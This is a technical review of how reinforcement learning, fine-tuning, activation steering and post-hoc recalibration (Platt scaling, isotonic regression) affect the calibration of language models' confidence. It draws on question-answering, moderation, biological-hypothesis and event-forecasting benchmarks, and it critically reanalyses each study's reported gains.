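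To find out why the token's probability was so high, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

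*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identifies another cause, which applies when the model's answer is itself a probability. GRPO normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, writing 1.0 earns 0.01 more than writing 0.9, and if it doesn't, writing 1.0 earns 0.19 less. On average 0.9 is better, but dividing by the spread makes the two differences equally large. The model then learns to write 1.0, because that earns the higher reward 90% of the time.

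In a synthetic test, GRPO drove predictions to the highest or lowest available value, which gave an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.75. Without this division, the ECE was below 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.82. A post-hoc correction could fix the ECE but not the AUROC, because GRPO had mapped very different probabilities to the same value.

### A separate loss for the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues keep GRPO for the reasoning and train the answer token separately:

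$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_d).$$

The GRPO term no longer acts on the answer token $y_d$. If the answer is right, the cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ pushes its probability towards 1. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option, because pushing the wrong answer's probability any lower could make the model state an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

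An idealised calculation shows where this loss leads. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, option $k$ is right with probability $r_k$, and that the model samples it with probability $p_k$. If the cross-entropy term acts alone, the probabilities settle where

$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{1-r_k}.$$

With two options this gives $p_k = r_k$, so confidence is accurate, but with five options confidence is too low. If the leading option is right 90% of the time and the others share the rest equally, its probability settles at 0.71. The loss can also improve discrimination, because the model has to distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones to reach these values.

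The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

| Test set | ECE: untrained | SFT | GRPO | Modified | Accuracy: SFT | GRPO | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 22.6 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

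The modified training gave a lower ECE than GRPO on all four datasets, at about the same accuracy. SFT gave the lowest ECE on three of them but was less accurate. The SFT models answer without reasoning first, so part of SFT's lower ECE may come from measuring confidence before any reasoning has determined the answer.

The results depend on the weight $\lambda$, which Yaldiz and colleagues set to 0.001. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 cut the smallest model's ECE from 16.0% to 4.3% on CommonsenseQA but increased it from 5.3% to 9.6% on OpenBookQA.

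### The advantage after Platt scaling and isotonic regression

In an appendix, Yaldiz and colleagues applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the GRPO models and to the modified ones. They fitted both corrections on part of OpenAI Moderation and tested them on other moderation prompts and XSTest. The table gives every ECE they report, in percent.

| Model and test set | GRPO: no correction | Platt | Isotonic | Modified: no correction | Platt | Isotonic |
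|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, moderation | 12.20 | 6.22 | 4.80 | 8.67 | 7.60 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-4B, moderation | 11.00 | 7.78 | 4.85 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, moderation | 10.68 | 10.68 | 4.07 | 7.11 | 6.15 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 20.22 | 10.89 | 12.82 | 15.48 | 9.69 | 7.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 12.21 | 4.93 | 10.98 | 8.89 | 5.67 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest | 13.54 | 9.61 | 1.62 | 6.41 | 6.90 | 3.52 |

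Before correction, the modified training is ahead in all six comparisons, by an average of 3.7 points on moderation and 5.1 on XSTest. After Platt scaling, it is ahead in four of the six, and its average lead falls to 1.4 points on moderation and 1.1 on XSTest. After isotonic regression, it is ahead in five, by an average of 1.3 points on moderation and 3.6 on XSTest.

Yaldiz and colleagues write that their training gives "larger and more consistent improvements" than post-hoc correction of GRPO. The table doesn't support this for isotonic regression, because GRPO with isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the modified training alone in five of six cases. They also write that correcting the modified models "tends to yield the best overall calibration performance", which is accurate, since the modified training with isotonic regression has the lowest ECE in five of the six cases.

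Even the small lead that remains after Platt scaling is doubtful, because Platt scaling left the 8-billion-parameter GRPO model's moderation ECE unchanged at 10.68%. A properly fitted Platt correction makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the calibration set, so it should have removed much of this overconfidence, as isotonic regression did. Averaged over the other two models, moderation ECE after Platt scaling is 7.0% for GRPO and 7.2% for the modified training.

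The choice of calibration examples could also have weakened the corrections. The uncorrected figures match those for the full test set, so the calibration examples may have come from the 500 training prompts. Estienne and colleagues avoid this in their own procedure.

All six models would have a lower ECE than they do after Platt scaling if each gave every XSTest answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on moderation. The ECE would be 8.0%, 1.2% and 2.6% for the three GRPO models, and 8.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% for the modified ones. So ECE can't show which corrected model has the more useful confidence. A Brier score or log loss could, but Yaldiz and colleagues report neither. They also give no error bars. XSTest has 450 prompts, so the standard error of a measured accuracy is between 1.5 and 2 points, and several of these differences could be due to chance. Finally, they used the test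 set to choose the best training checkpoint, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new data.

The AUROC is better evidence for the modified training.

| Model | Moderation: untrained | SFT | GRPO | Modified | XSTest: untrained | SFT | GRPO | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
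| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The modified training had a higher AUROC than GRPO in all six cases, though by less than 0.01 for the largest model on moderation. Much of the gain for the smaller models comes from avoiding drops in AUROC that GRPO caused. On XSTest, GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.56, while the modified training left it at 0.71. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes a loss of discrimination under GRPO-style training. In the Qwen3 results, though, GRPO raised the AUROC as often as it lowered it.

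### Steering and fine-tuning with ambiguity directions

A model should be less confident when a question has two possible meanings, even if it has learned the relevant facts. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) looked for a representation of such ambiguity in seven models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It used 907 pairs of ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other".

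For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two sentences to get a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in activation space. They then chose the layer where moving activations along these directions changed the model's judgment of ambiguity more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

Steering uses a direction without any training. While the model reads a question, it adds a multiple of the direction to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the chosen layer:

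$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\rho\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

where $\rho$ is the typical length of the activations and $\alpha$ is the strength. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best strength for option probabilities was 200%, the highest that Nikas and colleagues tried. The added vector was therefore twice as long as the activations themselves, which is a large disturbance.

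The second method is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on correct answers, with 5,000 training questions from MMLU. The third, Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning (DART), adds a penalty to LoRA. For question $i$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i} + \lambda_i\,\bigl\lVert(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_{0,i})\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{0,i}$ and $\mathbf{h}_i$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto the ambiguity directions, and $\lambda_i$ is the model's current probability for the correct answer. The penalty allows changes along the ambiguity directions and discourages all others.

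DART also differs from LoRA in how it weights the cross-entropy term, which is unrelated to ambiguity. Once the model gives the correct answer 90% probability, the term has a weight of only 0.1, so training pushes the model much less towards certainty on questions it already knows. Wang and colleagues found that training on such questions causes overconfidence. To separate the effect of the weighting from that of the ambiguity directions, Nikas and colleagues also ran DART with random directions instead.

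### Scores before correction

Nikas and colleagues measure calibration with smooth ECE, which replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with a smoothed curve. Their other main measure is AUC-EURO, which Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, designed to reward informative confidence as well as calibration. It imagines a user who trusts an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $\tau$:

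$$\text{EURO}(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

A high threshold suits a risky task, where rejecting a wrong answer matters more than accepting a right one. AUC-EURO is the average of this score over all thresholds, with a perfect score of 1.

AUC-EURO is closer to the Brier score than to AUROC, despite its name. Averaging the numerator over all thresholds gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(1-c)^2$ for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12c^2$ for a wrong one. When half the answers are right, AUC-EURO equals 1 minus the Brier score. At other accuracies it weights the thresholds differently, but for a fixed set of answers it still rewards accurate probabilities. It improves with calibration, discrimination or accuracy, so a raw gain doesn't show which of them changed.

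On MMLU and TruthfulQA, steering reduced the overconfidence of Llama-3.3-70B's option probabilities only slightly. LoRA reduced it more, and DART reduced it the most, with little change in accuracy. The adapters were trained only on MMLU questions, so the TruthfulQA result tests transfer.

The table gives the same model's scores on AmbigQA, where it writes short answers to often ambiguous questions. Confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The constant was calculated for comparison.

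| Version | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Untrained, constant equal to its accuracy | 0 | 0.753 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

DART raised AUC-EURO by 0.238, but a constant confidence would have raised it by 0.213, or about 90% as much. Steering did far worse than the constant. DART had the lowest smooth ECE of the trained versions, yet its AUC-EURO was only 0.001 above LoRA's and 0.004 above that of DART with random directions.

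Gains were generally smaller for verbalized confidence. For Llama-3.3-70B, steering made little difference on MMLU or TruthfulQA, and DART improved AUC-EURO only on MMLU. Formatting also affects these scores, because Nikas and colleagues count any response without a valid answer and confidence as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Llama-3.1-8B often produced such responses on AmbigQA after LoRA or DART, so its scores there partly measure whether it followed the required format.

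### Which gains survive correction

Nikas and colleagues applied four corrections to every version: temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration. Beta calibration multiplies $\log c$ and $-\log(1-c)$ by separate numbers and adds a constant, so it can correct high and low confidences by different amounts. For MMLU, they fitted the corrections on validation questions. For TruthfulQA, they divided the questions into ten parts and corrected each part with a fit to the other nine.

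They show the recalibrated scores only in charts. The corrections greatly reduced smooth ECE without changing the models' weights. The table shows what happened to the gains in AUC-EURO over the untrained model when the trained and untrained models had the same type of correction.

| Method | Gain over the untrained model, option probabilities |
|---|---|
| Steering | Survives only for Llama-3.3-70B |
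| LoRA | Survives, with the same pattern in all seven models |
| DART | Survives, with the same pattern in all seven models |

So for six of the seven models, a post-hoc correction could provide whatever steering gained. The gains from LoRA and DART are better evidence that training adds something. Once both models are well calibrated, a higher AUC-EURO must come mostly from better discrimination or higher accuracy, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The claim about all seven models covers only option probabilities. For verbalized confidence, Nikas and colleagues charted corrected scores only for Llama-3.3-70B, and they caution that the gains from training and correction are not always additive.

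Unlike Yaldiz and colleagues, they report 95% intervals and significance tests adjusted for multiple comparisons. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out variation between training runs, which was large for two of the four models in the CALM study.

The tests after correction also compare each method only with the untrained model. They support the claim that fine-tuning helps, but not that DART is still better than LoRA, or that ambiguity directions are still better than random ones. On AmbigQA, correction could reverse the order of DART and LoRA. About half of the answers there are right, so removing all calibration error would raise AUC-EURO by at least roughly the square of the smooth ECE. That minimum is 0.016 for LoRA and 0.008 for DART, which would put LoRA ahead, 0.793 to 0.786. Either gain could be larger, so the final order is uncertain, but DART's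 better raw calibration isn't evidence that it would still be better after correction.

The study also doesn't test a classifier trained on the frozen model's activations, although Subramani and colleagues had found that such classifiers do well on the same measure. Averaged over six models on MMLU, AUC-EURO was 0.72 for raw confidence and 0.79 after a smooth post-hoc correction. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.83 using activations from the later layers. When Qwen3-30B wrote calls to software tools, the best such classifier reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for Platt scaling, but for summaries of scientific papers the difference was less than 0.01. Some of what LoRA and DART add on MMLU may therefore already be present in the frozen model's activations, where a classifier could read it without changing the weights.

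## Forecasting whether biological hypotheses hold

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had models judge a fixed list of biological hypotheses, half of them true, so a model can't lower its Brier score merely by giving better answers. They also recalibrated all seven models and published the scores, which readers can use to calculate how much of the gain from training could have come from rescaling instead.

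### The task

The EDB-Bio benchmark gives a model a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model then assigns a probability that one further, hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The cases come from three public data collections.

| Domain | Hypothesis | Supported if |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | A drug raises (or lowers) the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line | Activity changes in that direction by a factor of more than about 1.4, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 |
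| DepMap | A cancer cell line depends on a gene to grow | Disabling the gene slows growth beyond a set threshold |
| GWAS | A DNA variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction | A published study found an effect in that direction, with a p-value below 0.00000005 |

In one Tahoe case, the forecaster must predict whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a stomach cancer cell line. The evidence includes results that encorafenib lowered the gene's activity in a lung cancer line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin cancer line. Another result is for a different drug in the stomach line, and three are unrelated. The hidden experiment found a rise, but a sensible forecaster would have been unsure given this evidence.

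Each domain has 32,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases, split evenly between supported and unsupported hypotheses. A forecaster who always says 0.50 has a Brier score of 0.25. AUROC is the chance that a supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than an unsupported one. The scores below are averages over the three domains.

### Three trained models

Igoe and colleagues trained three models, called Ibis0, from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained two of them by reinforcement learning with the reward $1-(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the hypothesis was supported and 0 if not. One of the two states its probability immediately, and the other first reasons in text ("thinking"). Ordinary GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes. The training algorithm used here omits that division.

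The third model is a classifier. A single linear unit replaces the part of the network that produces text, and training adjusts the whole network to minimise log loss. The version that the researchers kept had trained on about 307,000 labelled cases (three passes over the training data, at 128 cases per step), compared with about 17,000 for the non-thinking reinforcement learning model and about 10,000 for the thinking one.

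The comparison models are Qwen3 before training, with and without thinking, and two frontier models queried in July 2026, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. The calibration error below is a metric related to smooth ECE.

| Model | Brier | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 0.3336 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.2973 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.2879 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
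| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2772 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, non-thinking | 0.1933 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, thinking | 0.2069 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.1771 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

Both frontier models have clearly worse Brier scores than a constant forecast, since their 95% intervals lie wholly above 0.25. Igoe and colleagues write only that the scores are not significantly better. Both models still rank hypotheses fairly well, and Claude Opus 5 ranks them better than the trained thinking model does. Their Brier scores are poor mostly because of the scale of their probabilities, which are usually too low.

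Low probabilities may be reasonable outside the benchmark. Only about 9% of Tahoe measurements are significant, and only 9.7% of the gene and cell-line pairs in DepMap are dependencies. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis 0.10 because about one in ten such hypotheses hold. On a list balanced to be half true, the same evidence would justify about 0.51. A low starting estimate makes less sense for the GWAS data, which come from a catalogue of published associations. Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.202 on those data, compared with 0.338 on Tahoe. Telling the models to assume a starting probability of 0.50 improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

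### Cross-fitted Platt scaling

Igoe and colleagues fitted Platt scaling, with its multiplier $a$ and constant $b$, to every model, trained and untrained, separately in each domain. They had set aside no separate calibration set for this, so they used a procedure called cross-fitting:

1. Divide the domain's 2,000 test cases at random into two halves.
2. Fit $a$ and $b$ on one half, by logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the model's probabilities.
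3. Apply this correction to the other half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, then score all 2,000 corrected probabilities together.

The researchers scored every case using a correction fitted only to other cases. They also refitted $a$ and $b$ each time they resampled the cases to compute an interval, so the intervals include the uncertainty of the fit.

Cross-fitting gives the two halves slightly different corrections, so two cases from different halves with nearly equal probabilities can swap ranks. For example, if $a$ is 0.5 in both halves but $b$ is 0.3 in the first and 0.2 in the second, a probability of 0.30 in the first half becomes 0.47, while 0.31 in the second becomes 0.45. This hardly mattered, as no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003.

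| Model, after Platt scaling | Brier | Fall in Brier | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 0.2315 | 0.1021 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.2148 | 0.0825 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.2055 | 0.0824 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1997 | 0.0775 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Ibis0, non-thinking | 0.1920 | 0.0013 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| Ibis0, thinking | 0.2062 | 0.0007 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
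| Ibis0, classifier | 0.1706 | 0.0065 | 0.021 | 0.080 |

Platt scaling, which fits two numbers per domain, took all four untrained models from worse than a constant forecast to better than one. It also brought the calibration error of three of the four to or below that of every uncorrected Ibis0 model. If calibration error were the only measure, the training would have achieved nothing that Platt scaling could not.

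### How much of the gain lay beyond rescaling

The Brier scores lead to a different conclusion. The table applies the gain identity from the section on what rescaling can change, and compares each trained model with Qwen3 in the same mode. The classifier writes no reasoning, so the table compares it with non-thinking Qwen3.

| Trained model | Raw gain | Recalibrating the untrained model | Gap once both are recalibrated | Leftover scale error |
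|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, non-thinking | 0.1403 | 0.1021 | 0.0395 | 0.0013 |
| Ibis0, thinking | 0.0904 | 0.0825 | 0.0086 | 0.0007 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.1565 | 0.1021 | 0.0609 | 0.0065 |

Rescaling alone would have given 73% of the raw gain for the non-thinking model, 91% for the thinking model and 65% for the classifier. The rest is a real effect of training, and the AUROC rose in all three comparisons. For the thinking model, though, the effect is small, and the 95% intervals of the two recalibrated scores nearly overlap.

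A more flexible correction than Platt scaling wouldn't narrow the gap much. After Platt scaling, the reliability term of non-thinking Qwen3 is still 0.0043, compared with 0.0006 for the non-thinking Ibis0 model. Removing both terms would reduce the gap from 0.040 to about 0.036.

The choice of untrained model matters more. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode lowers its recalibrated Brier score from 0.2315 to 0.2148 without any training. Against that baseline, the gap is 0.023 for the non-thinking Ibis0 model and 0.044 for the classifier. Thinking takes more computation per forecast, so the trained models are still faster.

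Recalibration also changes the comparison with the frontier models. Before recalibration, the three Ibis0 models led Claude Opus 5 by 0.07 to 0.10. Afterwards, the classifier leads by 0.029 (0.1706 against 0.1997), the non-thinking model leads by 0.008 with overlapping intervals, and the thinking model is slightly behind. The classifier's remaining lead over a much stronger general model is good evidence that it learned something about these data.

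### What the classifier learned

The gap between the recalibrated scores is far from even across the domains.

| Domain | Ibis0, non-thinking | Ibis0, thinking | Ibis0, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| DepMap | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| GWAS | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.096 |

GWAS contributes the most to the gain, but its share depends least on weighing evidence. When Igoe and colleagues gave the classifier a GWAS hypothesis with no evidence, it assigned the correct verdict an average probability of 0.73. Adding sixteen results raised that by only 0.05. On DepMap, the probability started near 0.50 and rose by 0.18. The researchers attribute the higher starting probability on GWAS to DNA variants that people tend to inherit together. If one such variant is associated with a trait, its neighbours usually are too, and the training data contain many of those neighbours.

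Some training and test data also overlap directly. The hidden result of a test case appeared as evidence in a training or validation case for 53% of GWAS test cases, 10% of DepMap cases and 0.6% of Tahoe cases. Removing these cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005 and didn't change the order of the models. The untrained models had also done better on the overlapping cases, so most of the difference is probably due to those cases being easier. But this check catches only exact matches, not the linked variants. Without GWAS, the average gap is 0.032 for the non-thinking model, 0.006 for the thinking model and 0.043 for the classifier.

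On Tahoe, much of what the classifier learned seems fairly simple. Igoe and colleagues trained a small model made of decision trees only on the numbers in the evidence, such as effect sizes and cell counts, without the names of the genes, drugs or cell lines. Its Brier score was 0.221, compared with 0.245 for recalibrated non-thinking Qwen3 and 0.203 for the recalibrated classifier. The trees closed more than half of the gap between Qwen3 and the classifier. No rescaling of Qwen3's probabilities could have done that, but it didn't require fine-tuning a language model.

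The study has no probe on the frozen Qwen3 model, so it can't show whether training had to change the weights. Each Ibis0 model also comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't cover variation between runs.

### How far each result moves the model

A forecaster can end up with a good probability and still react too strongly to each new piece of evidence. To study this, Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one result at a time and measured the change in the model's log-odds after each,

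$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ results. They then compared these changes with the changes in the odds that the outcomes justified. The slope of that relation, $\beta$, is 1 for a model whose updates are the right size and below 1 for a model that overreacts. It was 0.13 for non-thinking Qwen3, 0.41 for the classifier and 0.89 for the non-thinking Ibis0 model, the only one whose interval included 1.

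Much of this improvement could also be a change of scale. The constant $b$ in Platt scaling cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from the next, so the correction multiplies every $w_k$ by $a$ and divides $\beta$ by $a$. With an $a$ of 0.13, the untrained model's updates would be the right size on average. Igoe and colleagues don't report the fitted values of $a$ or any slopes after recalibration.

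The same applies to their consistency test. They gave the models a supporting result, a constructed refuting result of equal strength, and then both together. A consistent forecaster's joint update equals the sum of its two single updates. The average discrepancy was 7.5 decibans for the untrained model, non-thinking Qwen3, and 0.9 for the non-thinking Ibis0 model (an update of 10 decibans changes the odds by a factor of ten). Multiplying Qwen3's updates by 0.13 would also reduce its discrepancy to about 1.0.

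The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between the size of a model's updates and biologists' ranking of the kinds of evidence by relevance. On Tahoe the correlation was 0.07 for non-thinking Qwen3, 0.09 for the classifier and 0.22 for the non-thinking Ibis0 model. Multiplying all updates by a positive number doesn't change this correlation, so reinforcement learning did change which results the model updates on most. All of these correlations are weak, however, and the classifier has the best Brier score even though it barely updates more on the more relevant evidence.

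Igoe and colleagues also used the classifier to choose experiments. Their method picks the experiment expected to reduce the classifier's uncertainty the most. The chosen experiments yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, about 2.5 times as much as when they simply asked a frontier model to choose. This is weak evidence for the value of calibration training, because the comparison changes both the method and the model. The non-thinking Ibis0 model did no better than the other models when simply asked to choose. They didn't run the method with a recalibrated untrained model, and they used the classifier itself to measure how much information each choice had yielded.

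### Calibration transfers to a new domain, discrimination does not

To see how well the classifier works on unfamiliar biology, Igoe and colleagues trained it on two domains at a time and tested it on the third. They compared these classifiers with non-thinking Qwen3 and with a classifier trained on all three domains. "Share kept" is the fraction of the three-domain classifier's improvement over Qwen3 that remained when the test domain was left out of training.

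| Missing domain | Term | Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | Reliability | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 86% |
| Tahoe | Resolution | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 10% |
| DepMap | Reliability | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 64% |
| DepMap | Resolution | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0% |
| GWAS | Reliability | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 58% |
| GWAS | Resolution | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.105 | −7% |

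Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in reliability transferred to new domains, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution did. The intervals for resolution on Tahoe and DepMap include zero, and on GWAS the classifier separated true from false hypotheses less well than before training. The gain that transferred was a better overall level for the probabilities, which is the kind of thing Platt scaling adjusts. Platt scaling can't supply the improvement in resolution.

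Even the transfer of reliability may be due largely to the benchmark's design. In each domain, half of the hypotheses are true, so a model that learns to centre its probabilities on 0.50 in two domains will also be about right in the third. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the result.

The Brier scores on the missing domain show how little the transferred part is worth by itself.

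| Missing domain | Trained on the other two | Constant 0.50 | Untrained Qwen3 with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| DepMap | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.209 |
| GWAS | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.240 |

The classifier beat a constant forecast of 0.50 only on DepMap. After Platt scaling, untrained Qwen3 did better than the classifier in all three domains, although the scaling used labels from each domain.

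### Does training remove the need for labels?

Igoe and colleagues argue that post-hoc recalibration cannot replace training because it requires labelled outcomes from the domain where the model will be used. They present their own recalibrated scores as a bound on what rescaling could achieve, not as a deployable method for new kinds of experiments.

The objection has some force, because choosing a correction without data is guesswork. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a Platt correction with $a$ fixed at $\sqrt{3}$ rather than fitted, on the theory that language models' forecasts stay too close to 0.50. The correction made the Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

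But training the three Ibis0 models also required labelled cases from the same domains, 32,000 per domain compared with 1,000 for each Platt correction. If a domain has outcomes for training, some of them can be used to fit the two Platt parameters. The objection therefore applies only to a domain with no outcomes, and there the classifier trained on other domains did worse on average than always predicting 0.50.

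A fair test for such a domain would give both methods the same data. One would fit Platt scaling to untrained Qwen3 on two domains and apply it to the third, just as the classifier was trained on two and tested on the third. The correction might well transfer, since non-thinking Qwen3 was badly miscalibrated in all three domains and all three have the same balance of outcomes. Igoe and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they have released every model's prediction for every case, so anyone could run it without querying a model again.

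The new base rate is enough to correct a model's probabilities if only the share of true hypotheses changes, and true and false hypotheses otherwise look the same as before. The right correction is then Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b$ equal to the change in the log-odds of the base rate. The Ibis0 models would themselves need this correction in ordinary use. For a model calibrated on balanced data and used in a screen where 9.7% of the hypotheses hold, $b$ is −2.23, so a probability of 0.70 should become 0.20.

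### Models trained on real-world forecasting questions

Rescaling can also greatly improve forecasts outside the laboratory. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had untrained models predict whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 of a base-rate forecast. Platt scaling improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148. A training method that produced the same improvement would look impressive if it weren't compared with Platt scaling.

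Several groups have trained models on questions about world events whose outcomes are now known, but most of them compare the result only with uncorrected forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on synthetic questions and questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On 1,265 later questions, the Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question, and the ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.062. They compared the trained model with the untrained model, OpenAI's o1 and the market price, but not with a recalibrated version of any of these. With GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards, 39% of the forecasts were below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 8% without it.

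In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on about 7,000 news questions, once for each of five proper scoring rules. All five rules reward honest probabilities, yet the ECE of the trained models ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. The model trained on the Brier score improved most on that score, from 0.1861 to 0.1648, and its AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.751.

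This study also lacks a recalibrated baseline, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what recalibration would achieve. Removing the untrained model's calibration error would lower its Brier score by at least 0.012 (the square of its ECE), more than half of the raw gain of 0.021. The higher AUROC suggests that training also improved discrimination somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that a single outcome is too noisy a signal for this kind of learning, and trains on market prices instead.

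Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) made the needed comparison in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, a paper promoting a different method. They tested two published forecasting models alongside the models they were fine-tuned from. OpenForecaster-8B was trained on 52,000 synthetic open-ended questions as well as yes-or-no questions, and Future-as-a-label-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news. The test set has 1,614 questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, and the corrections were fitted on 1,917 earlier ones. The table gives Brier scores and the AUROC before correction.

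| Model | No correction | Platt | Isotonic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.633 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.661 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.677 |

The Platt column understates what rescaling can do. Dai and colleagues apply the two parameters to the probability instead of its log-odds, and a correction of that form changes probabilities even when they are already well calibrated. It made the trained 32-billion-parameter model slightly worse. Isotonic regression is a fairer comparison, and using it in the identity gives these results.

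| Trained model | Raw gain | Recalibrating the untrained model | Gap once both are recalibrated | Leftover scale error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

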